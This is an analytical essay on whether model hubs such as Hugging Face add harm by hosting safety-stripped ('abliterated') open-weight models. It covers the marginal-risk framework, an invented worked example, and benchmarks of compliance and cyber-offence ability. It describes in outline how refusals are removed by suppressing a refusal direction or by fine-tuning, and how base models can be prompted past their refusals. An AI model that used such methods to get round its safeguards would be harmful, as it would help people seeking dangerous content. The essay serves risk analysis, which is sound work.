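# Does hosting safety-stripped AI models add harm when base models and stripping tools are already public?

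## What are safety-stripped models, and what does a model hub do with them?

A safety-stripped model is an AI language model that a third party has altered to answer harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. People share these models under labels such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". Thousands of them are on Hugging Face, a model hub, which is a website where people publish, search for and download AI models. Some critics want hubs to take these models down. Others reply that a takedown would achieve nothing, because anyone can download an unaltered model and remove its refusals with free software.

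### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model. It has learned much of what was in the text, including chemistry and computer code, but it only continues documents. If a user types in a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions of the same kind, as if continuing an exam paper.

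The second stage turns the base model into something people can talk to. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good replies, and teach it which requests to refuse. The NPR reporter Huo Jingnan explained in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that large numbers of workers do this teaching at the big AI companies. Even so, models still answer some harmful requests and annoy users by refusing some innocent ones. The original release is the version that a developer publishes at the end of this stage, with its refusals in place.

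Refusal training mostly leaves the model's knowledge where it was. A model that declines to explain how a piece of malware works usually still has the material for the explanation in its weights, and what the training changed is whether the explanation comes out. So someone who strips a model adds nothing to what it knows. A stripped copy of a weak model is a weak model that rarely says no. (Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text. Early research suggests that this makes harmful answers about biological weapons less frequent, and removing refusals does not by itself supply what a model never learned.)

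The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, on their own servers. Users send text and get text back, and the company can watch the traffic, filter it and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. OpenAI has released some of these models, as have Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Anyone can download one, run it on their own computer without an internet connection and change its weights. The developer does not see what people ask it and cannot recall copies already downloaded. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

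There are two main ways to remove refusals. One is to train the model further on examples in which it complies with every request. The other, abliteration, edits the weights, without retraining, to cancel the internal signal that leads to a refusal.

Abliteration grew out of basic research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues looked for the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a chat model about to refuse from one about to help. In each model they studied, a single pattern (a "direction", in the mathematical sense) largely determined whether the model refused. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in the test. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions too.

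*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found a distinct direction for each of the 11 kinds of refusal it tested, and removing a direction left some of the machinery of refusal in place. This may partly explain why stripped models still sometimes refuse. The usual measure of stripping is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. One uploader, quoted by Stokel-Walker in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) for the AI publication Transformer, advertises a stripped version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests, a compliance rate of 92.5%. The compliance rate doesn't measure whether the answers are correct or useful to someone planning harm.

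### What a hub supplies besides storage

Any server can store a file of weights, but most of what Hugging Face provides is help finding models. According to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, more than 18 million people use the hub to share over 3 million models. Finding a particular one among that many would be hopeless without help.

Each model has its own page, where the uploader describes it and attaches tags. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can make up any tag they like. Its example is "finance", but "abliterated" works the same way. Visitors can filter the catalogue by task, language or licence. They can also search the text of the descriptions, since Hugging Face's *Full-text search* indexes every model page.

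Less obviously, a hub also helps people find stripped models by linking altered models to their originals. Someone who uploads an altered model can name its parent, and the site then lets visitors list all the models descended from that parent. (Hugging Face calls the parent the "base model", whether or not it has had refusal training.) So a person who has heard only of a famous original release can start at its page and find the stripped versions without knowing the word "abliterated", provided that their uploaders named the parent.

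Download counts help a newcomer choose among dozens of near-identical copies, but they are a poor guide to how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company counts requests for certain files on its servers and collects no extra information from the user. One person may download a model many times, and a person who downloads it once may pass it to others or never open it.

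The full weights of a capable model are often too big for a home computer, so volunteers publish copies that they have compressed (by storing each number less precisely) or converted to a format that ordinary machines can handle. Hugging Face encourages this, advising uploaders to offer compressed versions for people with limited computing power. Many of these copies have a "Use this model" button on their pages. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio*, the button can open the model directly in a desktop chat program, or offer the program for download if the visitor does not have it. The visitor can then type into a chat window without having to write any code.

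These features were built for models in general, so a hospital's research group and a hobbyist translating poetry use the same search box and the same button. Visitors sometimes face a small extra step. An uploader can mark a model as not for all audiences, which makes visitors click through a notice, and at least one stripped model requires visitors to accept conditions before they can reach the files.

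### How many there are

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024. WYSU reported that it listed over 6,000 by May 2026. Stokel-Walker's figure for July 2026 is more than 6,500, but it includes models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (after a popular stripping tool), so comparing it with the May figure does not reliably measure growth. The tenfold rise since 2024 is too large for differences in labelling to explain. It followed the arrival of tools that automate abliteration, which used to require a specialist. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber models stripped by other methods.

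Counts based on labels miss any model whose uploader didn't label it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories (a repository is the folder that holds one upload) and described a growing number of modified models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), which also included repackaged copies, counted 12,360 repositories by early March 2026. Out of the site's 3 million models, 6,500 is about 0.2% and 12,360 is about 0.4%.

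How people use them is much harder to find out, because the models run on private computers and nobody tracks their use. The available evidence is anecdotal. Several people on X said that they had made pornography with abliterated models. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic, the stripping tool. The recommendation didn't mention ready-made stripped models, which counts against blaming the hubs, but one forum post is weak evidence either way.

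### What Hugging Face forbids

At first sight, Hugging Face's content policy looks strict enough to cover all safety-stripped models. It bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" (archived by the monitoring service ConductAtlas as *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*). It also bans terrorist content, harassment, sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without consent (ConductAtlas, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*).

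The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply to safety-stripped models. Removing a model's refusals lets it write malicious code, but also crude jokes and frank answers about drug doses. As Stokel-Walker also points out, doing so does not show that anyone built the model for attacks. A looser reading that banned any model able to generate malicious code would also cover many original releases, because they can write working code and users can often prompt them past their refusals. The rule is easier to apply when uploaders advertise a model for offensive hacking. Hugging Face took down one such model in early October 2026, but it left up others with similar marketing and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

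The bans on terrorist and sexual content don't fit stripped models any better. They suit things a moderator can look at, such as an image or a post, whereas a language model produces propaganda only when someone asks for it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) centred the policy on consent, both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. That idea works well against a model that makes fake nudes of a real woman, but a stripped text model doesn't depict anyone.

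ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes one clause that covers what content could be used for, regardless of its maker's intent. The clause requires anyone who uploads a model to first try to reduce the chance that it "could be used to generate" sexual material involving children or material that supports terrorism. Deliberately removing a model's refusals seems to conflict with that requirement. But ConductAtlas, a monitoring service, labels the clause as a duty on Australian users, so it may not bind anyone else.

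Hugging Face could remove every stripped model under its present terms, even if the models don't fit its specific content rules perfectly. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* records that the company has reserved the right to act against further kinds of content as progress in machine learning brings "evolving challenges". The models remain because the company has chosen to keep them, or at least has not acted to remove them.

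Nvidia, the chipmaker, may soon have a say in how Hugging Face handles stripped models. On 3 September 2026 it announced that it had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), that was still the target on 4 December, and regulators had not yet cleared the deal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will stay open to models "from every model builder", but he did not mention stripped models in the announcement.

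### The dispute

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the freely available models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but distinguished this from handing out finished models on a mass scale without restriction. The argument concerns people who want a model that never refuses but would not go to the trouble of making one, and who can now find one by searching.

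Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, thinks the whole framing is wrong. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine", and in the WYSU story compares AI models to search engines and treats criminal use as something that comes with any tool. The models do have honest uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice and worries about these models, grants that they help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE says that police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Weidmann's political argument is probably stronger. Weidmann argues that a handful of companies now decide which questions a machine may answer, and that if platforms removed the unrestricted models, the powerful would keep theirs while everyone else lost them, which would "lock in power structures forever".

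These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Weidmann is describing what a stripped model is, and a neutral tool can still do more damage when a popular website gives it to everyone who asks. Woodward claims that a hub puts stripped models in the hands of some people who would otherwise have gone without and who will do harm with them. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether the tool is neutral, and Woodward hasn't quantified it. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

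## What should a hosted copy be compared with?

People who claim that removing stripped models prevents nothing are comparing a situation in which a hub hosts them with one in which it doesn't. They rarely describe the second situation in detail, though the effect of removal depends on those details. Two people may disagree completely about that effect and both be right, if one is picturing a single deleted upload and the other is picturing every large hub removing its stripped models.

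### Four sizes of takedown

Deleting one stripped model from a hub prevents almost nothing, because volunteers have usually copied it already. 10a Labs found that volunteers had repackaged each original stripped model an average of 2.4 times, and that copies had also reached the online catalogue of Ollama, a program for running models at home. After the researchers had collected their data, one busy uploader's account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 repackaged models, but other copies remained available.

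A hub could instead remove all the stripped models it hosts. Ollama would still have its copies, and other sites might too (10a Labs did not survey ModelScope, a Chinese hub, or people's private servers). The effect would then depend on how many of the people who look on Hugging Face would try another site. The hub would also miss some models, because platforms like Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, as Casper and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

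If all the large hubs did the same, few people would come across a finished stripped model on a well-known site. A determined person could still get one from a small site or a file-sharing network, pay for access to one, or make one.

The largest takedown would also remove the stripping tools. It is the only one of these measures that would address the objection that anyone can strip a model with free software. Model hubs could not do this alone, because GitHub, where programmers share code, also hosts the tools. After members of Congress watched a demonstration of abliterated models, Representative Andy Ogles said such software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR's Huo Jingnan pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. Even if the tools were removed, the underlying research would stay public, and a capable programmer could use it to write a new tool.

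These cases are easy to confuse. The survival of copies after a deletion is good evidence that deleting single uploads is futile, but weak evidence about what would happen if every large hub acted at once.

### What people would use instead

When a hosted copy disappears, each person who wanted it turns to their next-best alternative. Some people would still get a model that doesn't refuse, because they could strip one themselves, download one from another host or pay for a service. Venice.ai, for example, commissioned its own stripped model and sells access to an uncensored one for 20 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words). These people lose some time or money to a takedown, but they can still do everything they could before if the substitute is as good as the copy they lost.

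Without a hosted copy, other people might use a base model, try to jailbreak an original release or a closed chatbot, or go back to a search engine. They would lose whatever extra help a refusal-free model would have given them, which could be a great deal or nothing.

The right comparison depends largely on the user's skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort the people who might misuse open-weight models into four groups. (They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3.) Ordinary users do not alter weights. Skilled developers can alter them on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have money and expertise comparable to an AI developer's. Tse and colleagues think the links between the groups matter more than any one group, because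 once a professional team has stripped a model and published the result, ordinary users can download and run it. So the claim that anyone can strip a model may be reasonable for developers but wrong for ordinary users, to whom a hub makes the most difference, although automated tools have narrowed the gap between them.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the usual method for judging what an open model adds. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. Its 25 authors, including one from Hugging Face and one from GitHub, thought researchers were reaching opposite conclusions because each was examining a different part of the problem. For instance, one study had found that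 open language models could give accurate information about pathogens able to cause a pandemic, while another pointed out that the same information was already on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure based on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst first identifies the threat, meaning a particular misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and their method. For example, "A person who can't program downloads a stripped model and uses it to write scam emails" is specific enough to assess, while "Stripped models help criminals" is too vague.

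In the next two steps, the analyst estimates how much of the harm would happen without the open model, then lists the existing defences against it, such as spam filters and criminal law. For a hub, the comparison is with a world that lacks its hosted copies but still has everything else, including the original releases, the stripping tools and whatever other hosts offer. For example, scam emails are older than language models, and a spam filter may catch them equally well whichever model wrote them.

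The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what would have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues allowed comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as with the present one, so an analyst may ask what would happen if all the large hubs acted together, even though they show no sign of doing so. The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could adapt, since a new risk is less serious if better filters would soon cancel it. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how fast models will improve.

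Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Many of the same researchers then wrote in a letter to the US Commerce Department (Stanford HAI, 2024) that the exception was a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which showed a marginal risk that existing defences did not deal with. They also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, saying that anyone who calls the risks of open models unique must show how the models differ from search engines, Wikipedia and closed models. That demand is reasonable, but an incomplete study leaves the risk unmeasured and does not show that it is small.

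Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but they were assessing the models of early 2024, which were far weaker than today's. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, partly because once someone has adapted a model for the purpose and shared it, non-experts find it much easier to use than a tool like Photoshop. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying image models, many of which run on a laptop or a phone, but they called a crackdown on distributing the adapted versions "feasible and warranted".

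That case closely resembles the dispute about hubs. The general models were public and people with the skill could adapt them, but the researchers who devised the marginal-risk framework still thought it worthwhile to restrict the ready-made versions. The parallel is imperfect, because a model adapted to make fake nudes has one obvious use and a stripped text model has many. But they clearly did not think that a public general model makes every derivative of it harmless.

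They also acknowledged the method's limits. It measures added risk without weighing it against the benefits of openness, so a hub could not base a decision on it alone, and it covers only the risks that someone has thought of. Identifying a case for joint action also doesn't make that action happen, which matters a lot when several hubs host the same models.

### Does each release excuse the next?

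Marginal risk is now a standard term, defined in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developers use it when deciding whether to release a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before the company released it. They trained it to refuse almost no unsafe requests, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The further-trained version was generally the most capable open model they compared, but only by a small margin, and they concluded that it posed "a minimal marginal risk" over the others. They probably overstated its lead, because they hadn't given the other models the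 same training. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The reasoning is sound for one release. But once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could compare a new model with it as well. If every developer adds a little risk and compares only with the latest release, the total risk can keep growing while each step looks harmless. Some call this the "boiling frog" problem. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman and colleagues called it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones.

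The difficulty is choosing a baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga separated a baseline without modern AI (the technology of 2023, say) from one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about saying which they used, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency a year later. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found at least six companies whose safety policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. They remarked that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. A LessWrong forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that a developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by dividing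 it into smaller steps, without slowing the overall pace.

Most of these critics would keep the concept but tie it to something fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), companies or regulators should first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then judge each addition against that limit. Tse and colleagues (November 2026) similarly want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, though they accept that a release adds little if it only duplicates what is already cheap and easy to get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries instead that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards, but it regards the question as unresolved.

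A reader of the forum post replied differently, arguing that a marginal risk sometimes really is small. The reader imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI and only a 10% chance of making it safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds only 3 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, and the third developer isn't being deceptive by citing it. But all three developers could make the same argument, and if all three stopped, the entire 89% risk would disappear.

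Thousands of stripped models are already on Hugging Face, so one more adds practically no harm. A moderator who judged each upload only by the harm it added would therefore never remove any, even if the collection as a whole did a lot of harm. It makes more sense to assess a policy that covers all stripped models than to assess each upload separately.

For such a policy, the useful part of the criticism is a set of conditions that Williams and colleagues drew up for AI companies. A company that weakens its safeguards to match a rival's leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if bad actors already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubted that the first two conditions always hold and thought the third unlikely. For a hub, knowledge and ease of switching probably matter most. A person who found a stripped model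 through Hugging Face's search box may not know that another site has it.

### A formula and a worked example

A short formula brings these considerations together. Divide the people who have a harmful purpose into groups with similar skills, work out the following for each group, and add up the results:

marginal harm of hosting = N × (p with hosting − p without hosting) × h

N is the number of people in the group, and p is the chance that one of them obtains a refusal-free model. The last term, h, is how much more likely a person is to do serious harm with such a model than with the next-best alternative. Other hosts, paid services and home-made stripped models affect what p would be without hosting, because they are other ways to get a refusal-free model. Base models, original releases, closed chatbots and search engines affect h, because people use them when they don't get a refusal-free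 model.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that every large hub removes its stripped models.

| Group | N | p with hosting | p without hosting | h | Expected harms with hosting | Expected harms without hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 5% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Middling | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Casual | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
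| Total | 11,100 | | | | 10.0 | 8.0 |

After the takedown, 98 of the 100 skilled people still get a refusal-free model, and the harm they are expected to do falls by only 0.1. But the total expected harm falls from 10 to 8. Three-quarters of that fall comes from the middling group, people who could do some damage with a model but often won't go to the trouble of getting one from elsewhere. In this example, the takedown prevents a fifth of the expected harm even though the most dangerous people carry on much as before.

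If only one hub removes its copies and another large host keeps them, expected harms would fall by only about 0.3, because most people would go to the other site. This assumes that p without hosting is then 0.995 for skilled users, 0.85 for middling users and 0.45 for casual users.

Now imagine that the two hosts are alike. Each can truthfully say that its own removal would prevent only about 0.3 harms, yet if both removed their models they would prevent 2. Adding up their separate effects misses about two-thirds of the total. "Others would supply it" can therefore be accurate for each host and badly misleading about the two together. (Whether it excuses either of them is a moral question, which the arithmetic doesn't answer.)

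The same formula applies to the other two sizes of takedown. Deleting one upload barely changes p for anyone. Removing the tools as well as the models would probably affect the middling group most, since skilled users can write their own tools and few casual users would have tried to use them. If it cut the middling group's chance of getting a model from 0.60 to 0.40, expected harms would fall by 1 more, to 7.

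The formula counts all serious harms alike, so it is best to run it separately for each kind of misuse, as the first step of Kapoor and colleagues' procedure implies. Preventing a fifth of a hub's contribution to mass poisonings would be worth much disruption, even if preventing a fifth of its contribution to petty fraud might not be. It is also better to report the number of harms prevented than the percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

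The formula treats N as fixed, but browsing a catalogue of uncensored models might give a few people ideas they would not otherwise have had. It also leaves out people with no harmful purpose who are themselves harmed, such as someone in a mental health crisis whose chatbot goes along with a suicide plan. Williams and colleagues expect such accidents to increase with the number of people who use a risky model, even when a similar one is already available. The formula also omits what legitimate users would lose in a takedown.

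### Which numbers are unknown

Nobody has good figures for any of the inputs. N is perhaps the least known, because nobody tracks what people do with these models. Download counts don't help much in estimating p.

To estimate h, researchers would have to compare what people achieve with a refusal-free model and what similar people achieve with their next-best alternative. Most published tests don't do this. Wallace and colleagues, for example, compared models with other models and with human experts. Those comparisons show what gpt-oss can do, but not how much better a novice would do with it than with a search engine. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

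Analysts can fill some gaps with informed estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. This method should work better for phishing, which has a long record, than for biological attacks, which are very rare.

Some errors matter much more than others. If the invented example had 200 skilled people instead of 100, the takedown would prevent only 0.1 more harms, because nearly all of them would get a model anyway. If h for the casual group were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the takedown would prevent 5.6 harms instead of 2. The casual group is so large that a tiny change in how much a refusal-free model helps a beginner can outweigh everything else in the table.

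The chance that someone would get a model without the hub may be the easiest input to study, because when a hub removes a popular model, researchers can look at where the model's users go. That chance depends on how many people know of other sources and how much effort they will make to reach them.

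## How well do base models and unmodified releases serve as substitutes?

One argument against removing stripped models is that a hub seems to add nothing by hosting them if anyone can download a base model, which has had no refusal training. A related argument is that original releases often answer harmful requests anyway, or do so after some persuasion. Both arguments concern h in the marginal harm formula, which is how much a refusal-free model adds to the next-best alternative.

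### Refusals in base models

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports refusals from several of them, though fewer than from the chat versions of the same models. The likely reason is that the web now contains many chatbot conversations, which makes an apology a probable continuation of a dangerous request. In some of the models, refusals depended on the same internal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models, so refusal training had apparently strengthened an existing tendency.

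These refusals are a weak obstacle because a base model's output depends heavily on the text that comes before it. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) got base models to reply much as assistants do, without retraining, by giving them a few sample questions with good answers. They also found that base models and their chat versions favoured the same next word at most points in a reply, and that the differences were largely in style.

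*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang et al., 2024) found that base models given suitable examples in the prompt answered harmful requests about as dangerously as models deliberately retrained for misuse. The researchers concluded that developers should not rely on a base model's poor grasp of instructions as a safeguard.

By 2024, a base model could substitute for a stripped one for answering a single question if the user knew how to set it up, which many people wouldn't. Desktop chat programs are designed for chat models, so a beginner who loads a base model into one will probably get rambling text and conclude that the model is broken.

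Those experiments also date from when people mostly asked language models one question at a time. The most worrying uses today, such as breaking into computer systems, involve a model working for hours on its own. The evidence comparing base models with finished ones at that kind of work is much less favourable to the argument that base models make stripped ones redundant.

### What later training adds

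Base models don't follow instructions reliably, which is their best-known limitation. Sample answers partly make up for this, but they have to cover the relevant kind of task, and the model may still revert to continuing a document instead of answering.

A base model is also worse at long reasoning. Recent models write out pages of working before they answer, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. Developers train this largely by setting problems whose answers a computer can check and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Base models show some of this behaviour because they are trained on worked solutions from the web, but much less dependably.

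Pretraining also gives a base model many examples of commands but no practice at using tools to carry a job through to the end. An AI agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. The loop may run for hundreds of rounds. A malformed command can stall it, and an early misunderstanding can waste all the work that follows.

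The boundary between pretraining and post-training has blurred a little. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai trained an earlier member of its GLM family. Pretraining used 27 trillion tokens and prioritized code and reasoning early on. A middle stage then used long documents and records of agents at work to raise the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Post-training, the stage that produces the finished assistant, came after that. A base model published after such a middle stage would have been trained on more agent work than the base models of 2023, so it would be a somewhat better substitute than the older experiments suggest.

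Z.ai has since published results that give some idea of how much post-training can contribute. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the company says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, quotes the company as saying that scaling up post-training was "all we did". The table shows a selection of both models' scores out of 100, as reported by Z.ai.

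| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Hard jobs at a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym | Finding known security flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
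| Terminal Bench 2.1 | An earlier set of command-line jobs | 81.0 | 88.2 |

GLM-5.3 scores 28.3 points on Terminal Bench 3.0, and 23.7 of them come from post-training that GLM-5.2 did not have. The gap between GLM-5.3 and the base model they share is almost certainly larger, because GLM-5.2 had its own post-training. Z.ai also ran both models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve exploiting security flaws. With two hours per task, GLM-5.2 solved 29 and GLM-5.3 solved 105. With six hours, they solved 39 and 130.

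The gains are uneven, partly because a score of 81 has less room to rise than a score of 4.6. Scores rose modestly for finding flaws, more than doubled for turning flaws into attacks, and rose by about 8 points on academic questions. Post-training seems to matter most for long jobs like those in Terminal Bench 3.0, which allowed the model up to 600 turns and ten hours per job, and ExploitBench, which allowed 300 rounds. A few sample answers at the top of a prompt are unlikely to replace post-training for such jobs.

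Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but outside evaluators' results point in the same direction. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, close to the company's 24.4 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

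*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.2 completed none and GLM-5.3 completed 4%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, completed 6%.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The company also says that the model's cyber ability grew faster than it expected. The ability that worries security researchers came largely from training that a base model has not been through.

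A stripped copy of GLM-5.3 starts from the finished model, so it keeps nearly all of what post-training added. Stripping can reduce a model's quality somewhat, though Anthropic saw no drop on science questions when it stripped GLM-5.3 for a test. A person who uses the base model instead avoids the refusals but loses the rest of the post-training too. Someone with enough money and skill could redo the post-training, but that amounts to developing a new model, and there seems to be little reason to do it when removing the refusals from the finished model is so much cheaper.

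GLM-5.3 is an extreme case, however. It has 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and needs data-centre hardware, whereas *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that more than half of the modified models on Hugging Face came in a format optimised for consumer machines. Small models are already worse at long jobs, so their users lose less of this ability by switching to a base model. Plenty of misuse also needs no agent, since a fraudulent message or a propaganda post is a short text in a familiar form, which base models are good at continuing.

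Some models have no base version that could serve as a substitute, because the developer never published one. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss only as a finished model that refuses some requests. A person who wants gpt-oss without refusals has to get around them with prompts, alter the model, or find a copy that someone else has altered.

Base models are therefore a fair substitute for people who know how to prompt them and want short answers, but a poor one for beginners or anyone who wants an agent. Many models have public base versions, but this is much weaker evidence that stripped models are redundant than it first appears.

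### How much more a stripped copy answers

The original release is a closer substitute than a base model because it has the same post-training as the stripped copy made from it. It follows instructions, uses tools and runs in the same chat program. The two differ mainly in how often they refuse, so what the stripped copy adds depends on how many harmful requests the original refuses.

Among models up to 2025, modified models complied with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified ones. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The requests included election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways to evade regulations. The gap appeared across prompts that risked fraud, psychological manipulation, physical harm and social disorder.

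Size made little difference to how well stripping worked. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as modified models with 70 billion. A home user with a modest computer can therefore run a model that complies as often as a large one, although its answers will be less informed and contain more mistakes.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, measured something similar in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, including 23 open-weight models and two stripped ones. The testers asked each question once, without following up or retrying after a refusal. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. One stripped model complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

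The 57% refusal rate is an average over all 27 models, including the two stripped ones. If each model received the same number of questions, and the stripped models refused whatever they did not answer, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time, which still leaves about 39% of questions not refused. Besides the refusals, 15% of all responses included a warning that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway.

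Wording mattered a great deal. The testers put the same technical requests in different frames, and compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Someone who is honest about wanting to hurt people gains far more from a stripped model than someone who is prepared to lie. Set against the stripped models' 89% and 100%, the difference is 72 to 83 points for the honest user and 47 to 58 points for the liar. (These are rough figures, because they compare two particular models with an average over many. A proper estimate would set each stripped model beside its own original.)

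Compliance also varied by subject. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations. A stripped copy can therefore add most on the subjects that developers guarded, and much less on avoiding detection and organising an attack, where the original models already comply with most requests.

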